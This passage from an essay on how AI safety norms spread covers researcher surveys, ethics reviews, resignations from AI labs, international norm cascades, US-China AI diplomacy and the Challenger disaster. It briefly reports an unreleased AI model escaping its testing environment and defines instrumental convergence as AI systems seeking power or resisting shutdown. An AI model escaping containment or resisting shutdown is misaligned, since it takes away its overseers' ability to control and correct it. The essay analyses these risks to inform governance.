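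Biologists also knew roughly what containment meant. They could seal a room, or weaken a bacterium and check that it died outside the laboratory. AI developers have no containment method they trust as much. An unreleased OpenAI model, for example, escaped from a testing environment.

The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut objects to Asilomar even as a model for biology. In his account, the scientists decided which questions counted. They concentrated on laboratory accidents and left aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans, issues that troubled many people outside the meeting. AI developers at such a meeting could similarly agree on how to test models while avoiding the question of whether to build them.

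### Three experiments with ethics in computing

Computer scientists have tried milder measures than a moratorium. Three of them differ usefully in how much a researcher loses by ignoring them.

Of the ways to change norms, codes of ethics have the least evidence behind them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, updated its code in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affected the choices of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read 11 short stories, each ending in a decision with an ethical side. Some were told to consider the code, and the others formed a control group. The researchers found that the instruction had no effect on participants' answers.

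Reading a code once before answering questions about imaginary cases is a weak treatment. The experiment does not show what happens in a firm where managers cite the code and colleagues object when somebody breaks it, and it would not detect an effect on people who already knew the code's contents. But the result is directly relevant to the many organisations that do little more than publish a code and ask staff to read it.

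In 2020, NeurIPS went further and required every submitted paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because the statement was poor, but they could refer serious ethical concerns to specialist reviewers. The conference received 9,467 submissions, accepted about 1,900, and rejected four on ethical grounds.

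Nearly all authors complied in some form, so the conference was able to make thousands of researchers write about harm, but it is harder to tell whether they thought about it. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) studied 300 of the statements and found that some described particular harms and the people who might suffer them, while others were vague. An author could satisfy the rule with a few general sentences about bias or privacy.

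The conference dropped the separate statement in 2021 and moved the question into a checklist, where authors report whether they have discussed possible negative effects. The checklist is easier to complete and review, but also easier to answer without much thought. Nobody compared the 2020 papers with similar papers written without the requirement, so the episode cannot show whether the rule changed any research. The requirement also came late in the process, because by the time researchers write up a paper, they have usually chosen the project, built the system and spent the money.

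*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes a Stanford University scheme that moved ethics review to the start of research by making it a condition of funding. Researchers who applied to one of the university's AI grant programmes had to state what their project might do to society and how they would reduce the risks. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read each statement and could send it back with questions. The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the choice of people consulted, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

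In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of respondents said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all the respondents were willing to go through it again. So few researchers replied that the true share influenced could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. They were also judging their own university's process, which they might need for future grants. Stanford has since extended the review to other programmes.

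Of the three studies, the one with the strongest design found no effect, and the most encouraging result came from asking participants for their opinions. These results are too weak a basis for ranking the measures, but they are consistent with what happened at medical journals and the NIH, where researchers changed their behavior once publication or funding depended on it. The Stanford panel also had the advantage of reaching researchers while they could still change their plans.

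NeurIPS could withhold a place to publish and Stanford could withhold a grant, both of which researchers needed. But a frontier developer pays for its own research and can publish the results on its own website.

### What AI researchers think about safety

Reformers in AI can build on concern about safety that already exists among researchers. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. In its 2016 survey, 49 per cent said society should give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time. The figure rose to 69 per cent in 2022 and was 70 per cent in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part.

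The typical respondent to the 2022 survey gave AI a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 per cent chance when the question specified a loss of human control (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A year later, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

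Researchers agreed about risk but not about how fast AI should develop. In the 2023 survey, about 35 per cent said that slower progress than the current pace would be best for humanity, while about 38 per cent favoured faster progress. About one in six of the people invited replied, and those with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to do so.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all seek power or resist being switched off because this helps with almost any goal. This is one of the most basic arguments in AI safety, so many experts seem to endorse concern without knowing the reasons for it.

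These surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and opinion has probably moved since. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Unlike respondents to an anonymous survey, people who sign a public letter can see who else has signed. In Bicchieri's terms, the letter changes what researchers believe their colleagues expect of them, but it does not yet let them see a colleague refuse to do the work.

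### A code for safety research

Safety researchers' own standards have also come under criticism. In July 2026 the proposal *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argued that these researchers had borrowed habits from a field with a different purpose. Most AI research tries to show what a system can do and judges it by its average performance, whereas safety research has to show what a system will not do, even when somebody tries to make it misbehave. A score of 99.9 per cent is excellent in most AI research, but for safety research the remaining 0.1 per cent matters most.

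An epistemic norm here is a standard for when researchers should accept a claim, such as the requirement that independent researchers be able to repeat the finding. As a pilot for a larger study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment for five signs of good practice.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | Plausible share across the field |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 | 17–69% |
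| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites an independent check of its main claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports results completely | 1 | 2–40% |

Ten papers scored by one person cannot give precise rates, as the last column shows, but they make it unlikely that independent checking is common. Nearly every paper stated its limitations, so the authors were open about their doubts, but either they had not asked anyone outside to test the central claim or nobody had done so.

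A second exercise scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle of the proposed code. Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but its average score is between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. The practices that score zero in every group are complete reporting and a structured account of uncertainty.

The code has eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, match the strength of a claim to the evidence, and state what a result does not imply. At least one independent team would have to try to break any major safety claim. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a committee would record what they withheld and why. The code is meant only to leave a record that outsiders can check and dispute, not to certify that a system is safe.

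Navaie expects some laboratories to comply only superficially, and proposes remedies that resemble those in the Gujarat pollution trial. A lottery would decide which important claims a third party must test, so that authors could not steer checkers away from weak ones. Journals and funders would also check random samples of the supporting material. Authors would have to disclose any access to a model that outsiders lack. In Nosek's terms, unequal access is a problem at the first step, because outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its owner keeps private.

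Laboratories would have little reason to adopt the code by themselves. One that did would pay for documentation, outside checks and reviews of dangerous information, and would invite hostile scrutiny of its claims. Its rivals would face none of this, and could use the time to build more capable models, attract funding and hire staff. Navaie calls it a coordination failure and suggests three ways round it:

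- Conferences and journals could refuse safety papers that lack the required evidence. Everyone who wanted to publish there would then bear the same cost.
- Funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, so that no laboratory has to pay for checking its competitors.
- Regulators could write the requirements into codes of practice and government purchasing rules, which would make compliance help a company to win contracts.

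Navaie would begin with the conferences and funders because regulation takes longer. That is sensible for academic research, since a similar approach worked for clinical trials. It is less promising for frontier developers, who gain much less from another conference paper than from an earlier release. Navaie concedes that none of the three removes the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability. Purchasing rules and regulation affect such a company more directly, but they depend on a government that wants to use them.

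A university group with two doctoral students may also struggle to produce extra documentation that a large developer can handle easily. Navaie therefore asks for shared testing tools, computing credits and grants for replication. The code might also discourage exploratory work, and Navaie proposes trials to find out whether it does before anyone adopts it widely.

### Leaving or staying

Researchers inside frontier developers can try to make their employer more careful, or they can refuse to take part, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. His resignation post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), describes three years of work at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

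He criticised staff at OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan quotes him as saying that those at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". In his view, Anthropic's staff believed that no rival would be as responsible as they were. If he is right about Anthropic, better information about the danger would not change what its researchers do, because they already have it.

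Two colleagues who remained at Anthropic publicly supported much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the decision to keep building.

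So concern was common and people could express it, at least on this occasion. But nothing in Coxon's account suggests that colleagues disapproved of carrying on with the work. He told *Time* of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted the race and tried to do their own part safely. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, that is a widely held worry rather than a norm against building dangerous systems.

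On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He admitted that he had spent years dismissing warnings because he loved his research, and he granted that researchers had real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources available inside the companies. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that each company must win because the others, or China, would behave worse.

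Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting researchers, but LawZero's existence also addresses the practical objection that safety researchers have nowhere else to do their work.

Gan's model partly supports the complaint about safety teams, since developers in it respond to extra safety research by going faster. But the extra research still lowers the probability of catastrophe, so under the model's assumptions, a safety researcher who leaves a company without slowing it down makes catastrophe more likely.

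A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made the case for working inside an AI company when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) nevertheless put the chance that the industry's technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits of percent, and thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies build superintelligence yet.

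He argued that this does not settle where a worried person should work. A developer can do things that outsiders cannot, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, producing credible evidence of it, and supporting regulation from within the industry. Slowing AI down would mostly give safety researchers more time, and someone has to do that research. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he wasn't sure. Even if it did not, one person's work there could still be worthwhile.

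Much of the disagreement is about what happens when someone leaves. If the company hires a less careful replacement, the departure achieves little inside the company and may do harm. If many people leave at once, the company may be unable to replace them, which would slow the work. As with other new norms, the first people to follow Bengio's appeal therefore give up the most and have the least effect.

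A researcher's resignation can also influence people outside the company. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon's post. Chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to the surge, so nobody can say how much of it Coxon caused. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings in earlier years. Nolan thought the difference this time was that senior staff who still worked at the company, including Hubinger and Marks, backed Coxon up, and their support helped make his resignation news.

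Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who felt trapped because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they quit, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they stayed. Benton doubted that governments would find the will to restrain the companies while nobody outside could see what was happening in them, and he thought outside checks could change the companies' incentives. Moving to an outside evaluator lets researchers keep using their expertise without relying on their former employer's goodwill, but an evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show or the law compels it to show.

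People who stay also have to trust their own judgement. Carlsmith worried that colleagues' opinions, a salary and shares in the company might bias his. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader argued that anyone who assesses a model's safety should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of the shares hardly entered his thinking, and another commenter pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee thought that his friends and the status of the job probably biased him more than the shares did.

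Carlsmith accepted the shares, partly so that he could give some of the money away and partly for his own security, but said he might give them up later. One commenter thought this would help within the company, because a person who argues for a costly delay is more persuasive if colleagues know he will lose money too. That may be true among people who know each other, but it does little for the public, who cannot tell whether a safety assessment cost its author money.

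He was more careful about his freedom to speak. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his own work there, and he said he would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. Most engineers cannot negotiate such terms. Engineers at OpenAI had a new reason to think about them in October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers over how they had handled sensitive information.

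## How safety norms change among governments

Joe Benton left Anthropic for an outside evaluator partly because he doubted that governments would be willing to restrain AI companies. The fourth premise of the argument for combining law, incentives and norms is that governments pass and enforce safety law only when their own incentives and norms support it. Votes, lobbying and rivalry with other countries clearly influence governments, but it is much less obvious that officials' shared sense of how a responsible state behaves has its own effect.

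Political scientists have looked for such an effect mainly in campaigns for rights and in efforts to control weapons. Their findings give a rough idea of what an AI safety norm would need in order to spread between governments.

### The three stages of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. Once enough governments have adopted it, the cascade begins and most of the others do the same. By internalisation, governments follow the norm as a matter of course and hardly anyone debates it.

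| Stage | Who spreads the norm | Main motives | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and their organisations | Empathy, altruism and belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | Governments that have adopted the norm, international bodies and campaign networks | Followers want legitimacy, acceptance and esteem | Praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions |
| Internalisation | Professions and officials | Compliance has come to seem obvious | Training and habit |

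The Swiss banker Henry Dunant was a norm entrepreneur. After the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for armies to treat the wounded and their medics as neutral. He and his colleagues had to overcome an older norm, under which commanders regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war.

During a cascade, governments often adopt a norm they once opposed. They may want other governments to see them as legitimate, partly because their own citizens notice what foreigners think. They may want to belong to a group, such as liberal or European states, whose members all follow the norm. Leaders also like others to think well of them, and campaigners exploit this by publicising the gap between a leader's promises and actions.

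Professional training helps make a norm habitual, but it can also hold a new one back. For example, economists at the World Bank resisted some projects to reduce poverty because they could not quantify the costs and benefits.

### Votes for women and a ban on landmines

Women's suffrage spread roughly this way. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, in New York State, in 1848, but by 1930 only twenty countries, about a third of those that then existed, had given women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

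The faster pace is not strong evidence by itself, because the Second World War and the end of colonial rule gave many countries new constitutions in those years, and Japan introduced women's suffrage in 1945 under American occupation. A change in where the pressure came from is better evidence. Before 1930, countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, but afterwards governments that faced no such pressure also granted it.

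The campaign against anti-personnel landmines moved much faster. By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban. Britain and France, which both made mines, began to support it in the middle of the year. In December, according to Finnemore and Sikkink, 124 states "ratified" the Ottawa treaty banning them.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines opened for signature in December 1997, but a signature only announces that a government means to join. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified at once, while many others took a year or more. The treaty was due to take effect about six months after the fortieth ratification, and it took effect on 1 March 1999, so the fortieth cannot have come before September 1998. More than 160 states eventually joined, so the norm spread widely, but over years rather than in a single month. The difference between signing and ratifying matters for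 AI because governments have signed many statements about it and ratified very little.

Some states' support for a norm matters more than others'. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the landmine ban, while Britain and France were more important because they produced the weapons. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without the support of every powerful state, as the landmine ban did even though the United States refused to join.

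The one-third threshold is less firm than the two examples suggest. Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative hypothesis and accept that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. Researchers have mostly identified tipping points afterwards, in norms that succeeded. Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the international temperance campaign never reached a tipping point.

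Finnemore and Sikkink report the ideas that norms spread more easily when they are clear and specific rather than vague, when they extend an existing rule, and when they protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the harm follows directly from its cause. A land mine that maims a child is an almost perfect example of such harm. The danger that a future AI model might escape human control is much harder to campaign on, because the harm lies at the end of a long chain of events and experts disagree about how to prevent it.

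### Experts in times of uncertainty

Governments also change their policies when they change their minds about what is in their interest. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, argues that experts often bring this about. He calls a network of such experts an epistemic community. Its members come from one discipline or several, and they share four things:

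- values that give them a reason to act on the problem
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
- standards for judging evidence
- a common set of policy aims

An epistemic community's beliefs about causes set it apart from an interest group. Haas expects its experts to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines those beliefs, whereas an interest group would keep lobbying. In disputes over whaling, for example, the biologists who studied whales were an epistemic community, but whaling company managers and environmental campaigners were not.

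Governments tend to turn to experts when a problem is so complex that leaders cannot tell which policy would serve them. It often takes a crisis to make them admit this. Leaders may also want experts to support a decision they have already made or to share the blame if it goes wrong. Experts' influence lasts longest when they hold posts inside government. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Haas's study of efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

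AI researchers only partly fit Haas's definition. In the AI Impacts surveys, most of them wanted more priority for safety research but disagreed about whether AI should develop faster or slower, so they lack a common policy. Navaie's proposed code for safety research suggests they also haven't agreed on what counts as good evidence.

### How arms control reached Moscow

Nuclear arms control is probably the closest precedent for AI. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories and models to judge what would cause or prevent one. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces these theories and models to a community of American experts.

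The experts also argued that defences against missiles could make war more likely. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might risk striking first. Its rival would then have reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis. Both countries could therefore be safer if neither could defend itself against missiles. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it because he thought there was nothing wrong with a country defending its people. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

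In Adler's account, American experts developed the ideas, the American government chose them as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. The experts belonged to several factions that united against rival views. AI researchers may therefore be able to influence governments without first settling all their differences, as long as they agree on something specific enough to negotiate about.

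Practical concerns could explain the treaty without the experts. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in missiles, and missile defences looked expensive and unreliable, so both governments had reason to limit them. But a government that still saw defence as harmless might have responded to the same facts by trying to build better defences.

Expert ideas did not keep the United States in the treaty once American interests changed. It withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* describes a similar disappointment. Scientists and strategists supported several programmes of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s, but many later faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

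Arms control also had practical advantages that AI governance lacks. Governments owned the missiles and could count launch sites by satellite. Private companies own most frontier models, and satellite images can't show what a company is training in a data centre.

### When norms follow interests

Many scholars of international relations doubt that norms change state behaviour much. They think governments adopt a norm when power and interest already favour it. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines fits this view quite well. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out, while many of the countries that joined had little use for mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave.

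These withdrawals also count against the stage model, because its stages run in only one direction. Finnemore and Sikkink accept that many norms never reach a tipping point and that new norms can challenge established ones. But critics object that governments keep disputing and reinterpreting norms after adopting them, and sometimes abandon them. The ban on torture seemed as settled as any norm until the United States authorised waterboarding after the attacks of September 2001.

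Governments' interests do not fully explain which norms they follow. More than 150 states have stayed in the landmine treaty, and few governments had an obvious interest in giving women the vote, especially those that faced no domestic campaign for it.

Haas accepts much of the sceptics' case. He writes that experts can influence the form of a policy, but the extent to which governments follow their preferences still depends heavily on the distribution of power between countries. One study in the same journal issue found that economists who planned the post-war economy could agree only on matters far from political conflict. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, conclude that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped to create. If they are right, good arguments about AI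 will have a lasting effect only if at least one powerful government adopts them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

For a while, several powerful governments backed AI safety institutes. Britain committed £100 million in early 2023 to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States launched its own institute that November. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for others. The institutes gave safety researchers posts inside government, much as the Mediterranean agencies had done for ecologists.

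| Date | Event | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, England | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on safety, and several pledged to link their institutes |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain refused |
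| February 2025 | British institute renamed | The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | American institute renamed | It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| June 2025 | G7 summit, Alberta, Canada | Leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes |

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the G7's 2025 statement does not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the same group of large democracies had published a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In 2025 the G7 worried mainly about the strain that AI puts on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

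Kraus finds the same change elsewhere. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to limit the risks of AI to elections. The pledge expired at the end of the year, and nobody tried to replace it at the next conference. NATO said in 2024 that it must promote responsible use of AI, and a year later published a plan to bring new technologies into service within 24 months.

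Counting words is a crude way to measure policy, and some of these events are ambiguous. The British government said it had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security. Its renamed institute stopped working on bias and freedom of speech but helped to launch the £15 million fund for alignment research five months later. Several institutes also continued to test models together. Even so, a norm of caution about AI requires governments to present caution as something that other governments should expect of them, and they had largely stopped doing so.

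### Why governments retreated

Economic growth was the reason governments gave most openly. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Britain delayed its AI bill but published a plan to take advantage of AI's opportunities.

France changed its position on AI regulation before Donald Trump returned to office. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for them and calling for voluntary self-regulation. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of complying with the Act could kill the company.

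Competition with China was the other main reason, especially in Washington. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused record losses in Nvidia's shares, and a prominent Trump donor compared the model to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Six months later the White House called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" in its plan for the technology.

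Many Republicans also distrusted the word "safety". Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy organisation of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called Biden-era censorship. Kraus accepts that the suspicion had some basis, because people use "AI safety" to cover misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as dangerous models. LaCroix and Mohseni warned against this kind of bundling. The Trump administration later asked companies for controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, which suggests that it objected to parts of the bundle more than to the whole.

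Other governments had to consider how Washington would react. The Trump administration had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and it lobbied against the EU's AI Act. Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to ease tensions with Trump may have been reluctant to press for AI policies he disliked.

### A failed cascade, a defection or agreement in words

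It is hard to say whether AI safety ever came close to a tipping point, because that depends on what counts as adopting the norm. The 28 countries at Bletchley were about 15 per cent of the United Nations' 193 members. About 60 countries, close to a third, signed the statement in Paris. All 193 supported a General Assembly resolution on AI that the Biden administration introduced in 2024, so by that measure every member had already adopted the norm.

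Counting only countries that have changed their laws, as Finnemore and Sikkink did for women's suffrage, gives a more plausible answer. By 2025 the EU's 27 members had binding safety duties for the makers of the most capable models, and hardly any other country did. By that measure, the norm was still in its first stage and no cascade had begun.

The United States is a critical state for AI in the strictest sense, since most frontier developers are American. A safety norm that the United States ignores does not cover most frontier models, whereas a landmine ban protects people in the countries that join even if the United States stays out. The change of president in January 2025 also fits the timing of the Paris refusal, the American institute's new name and the G7 statement, but it cannot explain the French change of position, which came more than a year earlier.

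France, Germany and Italy endorsed the Bletchley declaration in the same season that they opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They could do both because the declaration did not oblige anyone to pass a law, which shows how little a government gave up by signing. The best explanation of the retreat is probably that governments had agreed mainly in words, and that the American change of course then made those words easier to drop.

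*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* offers a more radical version of this explanation, in which governments never meant the same thing by "safety". Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They measured which words appeared within about 15 words of each other more often than expected by chance.

| Texts from | Words most closely linked to "safety" | What "safety" mostly concerns, in Guo and Zhang's reading |
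|---|---|---|
| The EU | Health, security, trustworthy AI | Products that officials can certify |
| The United States | Robustness, reliability, risk mitigation | Systems that companies can improve |
| China | Stability, testing, rights and interests | Social order and online content |

Part of the Chinese result comes from the language, because *anquan* means both safety and security. The texts also differ in kind. The EU's include a law about certifying products, so certification terms were bound to be prominent, while the American ones include an executive order that Trump has since revoked. Guo and Zhang conclude that cooperation fails because the three governments are not regulating the same thing. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that agreement on the word "safety" is weak evidence of what a government will do. Governments with very different laws can still agree on something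 more specific, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on missile defences.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American policy changed again in 2026, this time after a series of shocks. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The talks would be the first under his administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In August an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment, and in September the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

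Xi then came to Washington. On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies.

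Haas would expect a government to look for expert advice after shocks like these. The administration turned mainly to company executives, who signed the accord and have a direct financial interest in its terms. The 400 scientists who called for an international regulator in October had no comparable role.

The United States continued to compete with China. On 2 October, less than a week after Trump agreed to the incident channel, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he would not cooperate more broadly. In mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Trump met Xi again, in Shenzhen.

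After that meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that a rule against launching major military operations without human involvement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The American position is therefore to cooperate on accidents and weapons and compete on everything else.

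China's official statements put more weight on joint governance. In May a foreign ministry spokesman said China and the United States, as leading AI powers, needed to work together to develop AI and govern it better, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, already included the phrase about human control, so the Chinese position has been steadier than the American one, at least in its wording.

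It also suits China's interests. In its 2023 initiative, China opposed using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold back other countries' AI, which is its main complaint about American chip controls. China has also looked for support elsewhere, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was getting ahead. A government that sees an offer of safety talks as a sign of weakness is unlikely to slow down in return.

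The two governments' accounts of Shenzhen do not match. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control of AI, but it does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. It also still refers to artificial intelligence, although the White House had said in September that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". These differences may be matters of diplomatic style, but they are a reason to be careful about treating Bessent's description as a joint commitment.

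These events support the fourth premise's claim about incentives. The American government talked less about AI risk when growth and rivalry with China seemed more pressing, and returned to the subject after alarming incidents made the danger harder to ignore. But the premise's "only when" is too strong if the incentives it refers to are commercial. California has more frontier developers to lose than any other state, and it still passed SB 53, though the law's penalties are small and California voters may have wanted it.

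There is less evidence that norms influence governments' AI policy, and the best of it concerns weapons. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump has reversed much of Biden's AI policy, but by Bessent's account his administration has accepted a broader version of this rule. One would expect this from Finnemore and Sikkink's ideas about which norms spread, because the rule is more specific than "safety" and extends an established belief that a responsible government keeps control of its weapons.

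Self-interest could explain the agreement just as well, since no president wants a machine to start a war. The rule may also demand very little. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is at least formally involved in the decision.

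The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year shows that the norm of human control over weapons is weak, but also why it may still be real. The department pressed the company to lift its ban on the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons, yet officials insisted in public that they did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. They would have had no reason to say this if nobody had expected human control.

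## How safety commitments erode inside organisations

Within two years of the Bletchley summit, several governments had openly put growth ahead of caution about AI. An organisation can also lose a safety standard, even one that is widely followed, without anyone deciding to give it up. Staff make an exception, nothing goes wrong, and the exception gradually becomes ordinary practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

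### The Challenger launch

Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch a space shuttle that its contractor's engineers thought might fail. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but from 1981 engineers found that it had eroded them on some flights. They studied the damage, recorded it and concluded that the rings could withstand it. Every safe return seemed to confirm this. By 1986, NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, were treating some erosion as an acceptable risk, although it had at first been a sign that the joint did not work as designed.

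On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference against launching the next morning, because freezing weather was forecast and cold might stop the rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

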